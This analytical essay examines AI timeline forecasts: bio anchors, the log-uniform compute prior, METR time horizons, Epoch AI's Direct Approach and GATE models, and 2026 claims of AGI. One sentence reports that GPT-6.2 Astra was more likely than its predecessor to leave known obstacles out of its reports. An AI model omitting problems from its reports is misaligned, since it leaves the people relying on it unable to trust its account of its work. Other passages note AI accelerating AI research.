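Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' spending figures have already proved too low, since by 2023 the most expensive known run had exceeded their forecast for 2024. Multiplying cost by FLOP per dollar gives about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the superforecasters' largest run and 3.8 × 10^27 for Cotra's. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26, about 20 times the superforecasters' figure and an eighth of Cotra's. Spending that doubles every 8.4 years grows 9% a year, whereas training costs have recently grown 3.5-fold a year. The slower rate could still be right for the decades after a plateau, which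 matter more for a forecast of 2050 or 2100 than for one of the next ten years.

The result of about 20% is not the superforecasters' own view. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the institute asked them directly, their median was 3.75%, with transformative AI defined as growth of more than 15% in world output in a single year. Hadshar thinks they would probably reject the model's assumptions, above all its distribution for the compute required. That distribution also limits what the comparison can show about growth, because if the requirement is low enough, transformative AI could arrive very soon even with the superforecasters' slow growth.

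*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* repeats the exercise with a model from Epoch AI that estimates the computing power needed from trends in language models' prediction errors instead of from biology. With Epoch's default inputs, which extend past trends, the model gives a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050. With the tournament's inputs, the chance is lower even by 2070, at 53% for superforecasters and 65% for experts.

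## What AI systems and other forecasts now show

The log-uniform prior takes account of only two facts about AI research: how much computation developers have used, and that they have not yet built human-level AI. Some people in the industry now dispute the second, and if they are right, there is nothing left to forecast. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people may one day trace artificial general intelligence (AGI, the industry's usual name for human-level AI) to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. The term was once confined to technical papers, and Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, writes that its meaning has shifted.

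### Whether the search has already succeeded

One reason for their claims is Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a program must work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar puzzle worlds without instructions. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra scored 99.9% and beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. That score depends on software that keeps OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning from one move to the next. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which treats all developers' models alike. The test's organiser, ARC Prize, said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzle worlds are not open-ended like real life.

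In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Inc. Russia reports that the proof has more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran independent technical checks, and the proof passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, has not yet recognised the problem as solved. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists several other results from the same ten days, but adds that people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the output.

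METR, which tested agents on NanoGPT, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that relies partly on another outlet, puts the horizon of the newest models at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. No model reached the required standard on work that needs judgement and has no checkable answer.

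These systems still fall short of the definitions in the earlier forecasts. Davidson requires software that can do virtually any cognitive task for no more than a human would cost, and current systems don't meet that standard for a large class of tasks, those that depend on judgement. Aschenbrenner describes a system that could take over an AI researcher's whole job, including deciding what to study. Cotra's definition involves economic growth of about 30% a year, and nothing like that has happened. Even on the routine computer tasks in the OSWorld 2.0 test, the model scored 72.6%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

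Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disputed Elon Musk's claim that superintelligence had arrived by pointing out that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). One reader replied that 17-year-olds have also had 17 years of training. LeCun's objection applies to definitions that include controlling a body, but Aschenbrenner's definition explicitly allows robotics to come later.

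### Scoring the prior on a single history

Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster spread belief evenly across the 17 orders of magnitude from the lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP to the evolution anchor of 10^41. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 2.7 orders of magnitude above the lower bound. Under this prior, the chance of finding human-level AI by that point was 2.7/17, or 16%. If the forecaster instead counts the whole field's search compute, about 10^28.5 FLOP by late 2026, the chance is 26%.

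Human-level AI has not been achieved, as the forecaster thought more likely, but this does little to vindicate the forecast. A 26% forecast is well calibrated if events given that probability happen about 26% of the time, and there is only one search for human-level AI to observe. Someone who was certain that human-level AI is impossible would have got a better score.

The failure to find human-level AI so far is only weak evidence against the log-uniform prior. A less extreme alternative is a bell curve over orders of magnitude, centred on 10^35 FLOP with a standard deviation of three orders. It gave a 98.5% chance that the search would reach 10^28.5 FLOP without success, compared with 74% for the log-uniform prior. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two should now have 57% in the bell curve and 43% in the log-uniform prior. Success would have been much stronger evidence, because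 the log-uniform prior gave it a chance about 18 times as high, so anyone who accepts Brockman's claim should think the log-uniform prior did well.

Partial successes can provide more data if forecasters state in advance when they expect each one. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* follows such a forecast by the same team, for tasks that a model must complete without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, their median forecast was that the time horizon for these tasks could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra's is already between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. This is evidence that progress is faster than the earlier trend, but it doesn't test the log-uniform prior, which implies nothing about seven-minute tasks. To test the prior, someone in 2020 would have had to give a range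 of compute for each milestone. Even then, a single improvement in training might have led to several milestones, so ten of them could amount to only two or three independent tests.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander checks Cotra's assumptions against later data collected by John Crox. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x, mainly because algorithms improved about 200% a year instead of 30%. Over six years, that difference compounds to 2.8 orders of magnitude. When Crox put the newer figures into a later model by Davidson, the estimated date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

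*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much compute AGI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. That verdict is premature if AGI does not yet exist, because nobody has observed how much compute it needs. Recent AI capabilities may suggest that it needs less than she estimated, but that conclusion depends on an argument about what those capabilities imply.

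### A worked update

Bayes' rule makes that argument precise. The forecaster lists possible values for the computing power required, judges how likely today's capabilities would be under each, multiplies these likelihoods by the prior probabilities, and rescales the results to add to one. The evidence must exclude the fact that human-level AI has not yet been achieved, because the prior already accounts for it.

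This calculation starts from the running example, in which 14 orders of magnitude of computing power remain and the middle path covers three of them in the next decade. The evidence is that models complete checkable tasks as long as a working week and help to prove famous conjectures, but fail at work that requires judgement. The likelihoods in the third column are illustrative assumptions.

| Further search compute required | Prior | Assumed likelihood of today's capabilities | Product | Updated probability |
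|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 orders of magnitude | 21% | 60% | 12.9% | 49% |
| 3 to 7 orders | 29% | 30% | 8.6% | 32% |
| 7 to 14 orders | 50% | 10% | 5.0% | 19% |

The chance of human-level AI within the decade rises from 21% to 49%. A sceptic might assume likelihoods of 40%, 30% and 20%, which gives 32%. Someone who finds today's capabilities almost inconceivable unless human-level AI is near might choose 60%, 10% and 2%, which gives 77%.

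History gives some support to the sceptic's likelihoods. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, told Patel in April 2025 that many AI milestones since 1950 had involved complex reasoning, as in chess and Go, without bringing general ability. AlphaZero learned board games with no human examples, but attempts to apply it to mathematics and other fields did not produce competent agents. But language models are more general than chess programs, which could do little except play chess. A single model can now write software, work on proofs and operate a computer.

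A forecaster can easily exaggerate the update by counting the same evidence several times. If time horizons, ARC-AGI-3 and the mathematical results each had the likelihoods in the table and were independent, the chance of human-level AI in the decade would be 85%. But the same models and training methods produced all of these results, so they are not independent.

### Whether capability trends now outweigh the prior

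The prior gives human-level AI only about a 7% chance in the next two years, even on the middle path. Extrapolating time horizons suggests a much higher chance. If the horizon is one working week and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year of 50 weeks in about 20 months, or the middle of 2028. A system that could reliably do a year of any remote work would meet most definitions of human-level AI. It seems reasonable to give the trend more weight than the prior over the next few years, because the trend is based on measurements of what systems can do, while the prior depends on an upper bound that could be wrong by ten orders of magnitude.

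Other evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz reports that the latest Astra is OpenAI's first public release to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

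But the estimated trend depends on which tasks are used to measure it. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over a year, the older figure implies growth of 4.6x and the newer one 6.9x. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, though neither model had changed. Measurement also becomes harder as models improve, because a test cannot distinguish between models that pass nearly everything. For this reason, the estimate of Astra's horizon without written reasoning spans about a sevenfold range.

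The gap between benchmarks and real work is a more serious difficulty. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark designers favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them, whereas real work is messier. He cites OpenAI data on how its own staff use AI, in which the length of real tasks that succeeded 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. The data cover only four months at one company, and staff may give better models harder work. Still, the data are closer to what the definitions require than any benchmark is.

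Naam's figures and METR's finding about Anthropic are compatible. Models can improve quickly on an index of test scores while the length of ordinary tasks that people can safely hand over to them grows slowly. This is because one kind of failure, such as poor judgement, can spoil a long task. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of its reports. A forecaster who thinks such failures will persist should extrapolate the time horizon for real work, even though there is less data on it, and rely more on the prior for the years after 2030.

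### Estimating the requirement from prediction errors

Trends in capabilities show how fast AI systems improve, but not how much computation human-level AI requires. Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimates this amount using Barnett and Besiroglu's method. They ask how much computation a language model needs before an expert judge can no longer tell its writing from a human's. If the judge would need more text than a scientific paper contains to tell them apart, the model can presumably write such papers.

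The calculation uses the model's prediction error, part of which is unavoidable because human writing is itself unpredictable. The excess error measures how much evidence each token (a word or part of a word) gives an ideal judge about where the text came from. For a judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% confident,

tokens needed = slowdown × 1.76 / excess error per token

The slowdown is how many times more text a human needs than an ideal judge. In the scaling law Epoch AI uses, which relates prediction error to compute, excess error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.154. Fooling the judge for twice as long therefore takes about 90 times as much compute.

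Epoch AI's central assumptions are a text of roughly 21,000 tokens and a slowdown factor of 53, for which the formula gives about 10^34.7 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. Because this is only a soft upper bound, Epoch AI moves every estimate two-sevenths of the way towards 10^25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, which lowers 10^34.7 to 10^31.9.

This adjustment has a large effect on the date. Suppose the largest training run today uses 10^27 FLOP and grows at the rates of the middle path, while algorithms improve threefold a year. Effective compute would then reach 10^31.9 around 2030 and 10^34.7 around 2035. The slowdown matters even more. Epoch AI's staff put it between 10 and 290, with a 15% chance that it is lower and a 15% chance that it is higher. Across that range, the unadjusted requirement varies by more than nine orders of magnitude, over half the distance between the lifetime and evolution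 anchors. The Direct Approach uses measured scaling laws instead of guesses about biology, but it still relies on a guess about the slowdown, which nobody has tested properly.

With Epoch AI's full range of inputs, the model gives transformative AI a 57% chance by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median of 2029. The 2050 figure is higher than the 70% in the comparison with the forecasting tournament, probably because Epoch AI later raised its assumptions about how fast spending grows and algorithms improve. Epoch AI says the results are not its authors' overall views. They come from extending past trends, and the model accounts only for the failure of training runs up to 10^25 FLOP to produce transformative AI.

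### Estimating it from economics

*GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, assumes by default that a trained system could do every task in the economy at an effective compute of 10^36.5 FLOP with the algorithms of early 2025. Users can choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP. Epoch AI took both the default and the range from Cotra's report, so they are not independent support for the biological estimates.

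GATE treats automation as gradual. It assumes that AI can already do 10% of tasks, and that this share starts to rise about six orders of magnitude below the computing power needed to automate every task. Each further order of magnitude then automates about another 15% of tasks. The log-uniform prior instead describes a single breakthrough, with its probability spread evenly over orders of magnitude. If GATE is right, forecasters will see widespread automation over several orders of magnitude before AI can do everything, which would give them much better evidence about how much more computing power is needed.

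The chance of human-level AI in the next decade depends on how far algorithms can improve. If GATE's range is the log-uniform prior, the largest training run grows from 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP on the middle path, and algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute reaches about 10^35.7 FLOP by late 2036. That is a third of the way through the range. But GATE's default settings limit all software gains after the start of 2025 to a factor of 10^4, so effective compute stops at 10^34 FLOP and the chance is only 13%.

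### Counting the capabilities still missing

Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's co-founder, told Patel that the compute in the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude over roughly the previous decade, while AI had gained perhaps three major abilities: playing complex games, using language, and abstract reasoning with code and mathematics. That is about one ability for every three orders of magnitude. Besiroglu thought developers could add only three or four more orders before data centres, power stations and chip factories took a sizeable share of world output. A complete remote worker might still need several more abilities, such as staying coherent over long periods, acting independently, and understanding images and sound as well as a person does.

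The argument gives a probability if we assume that major abilities arrive at random, at an average of one per three orders of magnitude of computing power. The middle path covers three orders of magnitude in a decade. The chance of gaining all the missing abilities in that decade is then 63% if one is missing, 26% if two are and 8% if three are. The forecast depends mainly on how the forecaster divides intelligence into abilities, which is at least as subjective as choosing an upper bound.

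Events since April 2025 count somewhat against the assumed rate. Models have gone from completing tasks of about an hour to tasks of about a week, a large advance in long-term coherence. Over the same period, the largest published training run has grown only about tenfold, but developers may have done much larger runs in secret. Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if an AI could finish a newly released video game it had never seen. ARC-AGI-3 resembles this test, but its puzzles are much simpler than a commercial game. He also gave the example of OpenAI reaching $500 billion in annual revenue, but its revenue is far below that.

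### What forecasters say

The heads of AI laboratories have recently moved their forecasts earlier. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and now expects it in 2028 or 2029. He still sees gaps in AI systems' memory, consistency of reasoning and ability to learn from new experience. Inc. Russia reports that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. The table lists these and other forecasts, with the date and definition of each.

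| Source of the forecast | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | 2026 | AGI, without a stated test | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg | November 2026 | AGI, without a stated test | 65% by 2028 |
| Direct Approach | 2023, with later revisions | AI as transformative as the industrial revolution, if past trends continue | 57% by 2030 |
| Erdil | April 2025 | AI that can do literally everything a remote worker does | Around 2045 |
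| Besiroglu | April 2025 | The same | About five years, or 20%, sooner than Erdil |
| Superforecasters' median | 2022 | Growth of more than 15% in world output in one year | 3.75% by 2070 |
| Log-uniform prior, middle path | Late 2026 | Human-level AI, with the bound at 10^41 FLOP | 7% by late 2028, 21% by late 2036 |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. AI could do all remote work years before the world economy grew by 15% in a year, since factories, laws and habits change slowly. The forecasts were also made at different times. The superforecasters answered before the release of ChatGPT, and Erdil answered before models could do a week's work. These differences don't fully explain the gap between Legg and Erdil, who disagree about how much AI still lacks.

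Agreement among the shorter forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* says that Kokotajlo reportedly based *AI 2027* on Cotra's model, but replaced her biological estimates of the compute required with his own. If so, that scenario and Crox's date of 2030 both depend on the same method of converting compute into progress. Legg revised his forecast amid the November results in mathematics and physics, some of which nobody has yet checked independently. A forecaster who has already updated on those results should not count Legg's 65% as separate evidence, except to the extent that it reflects what Legg knows from inside Google DeepMind.
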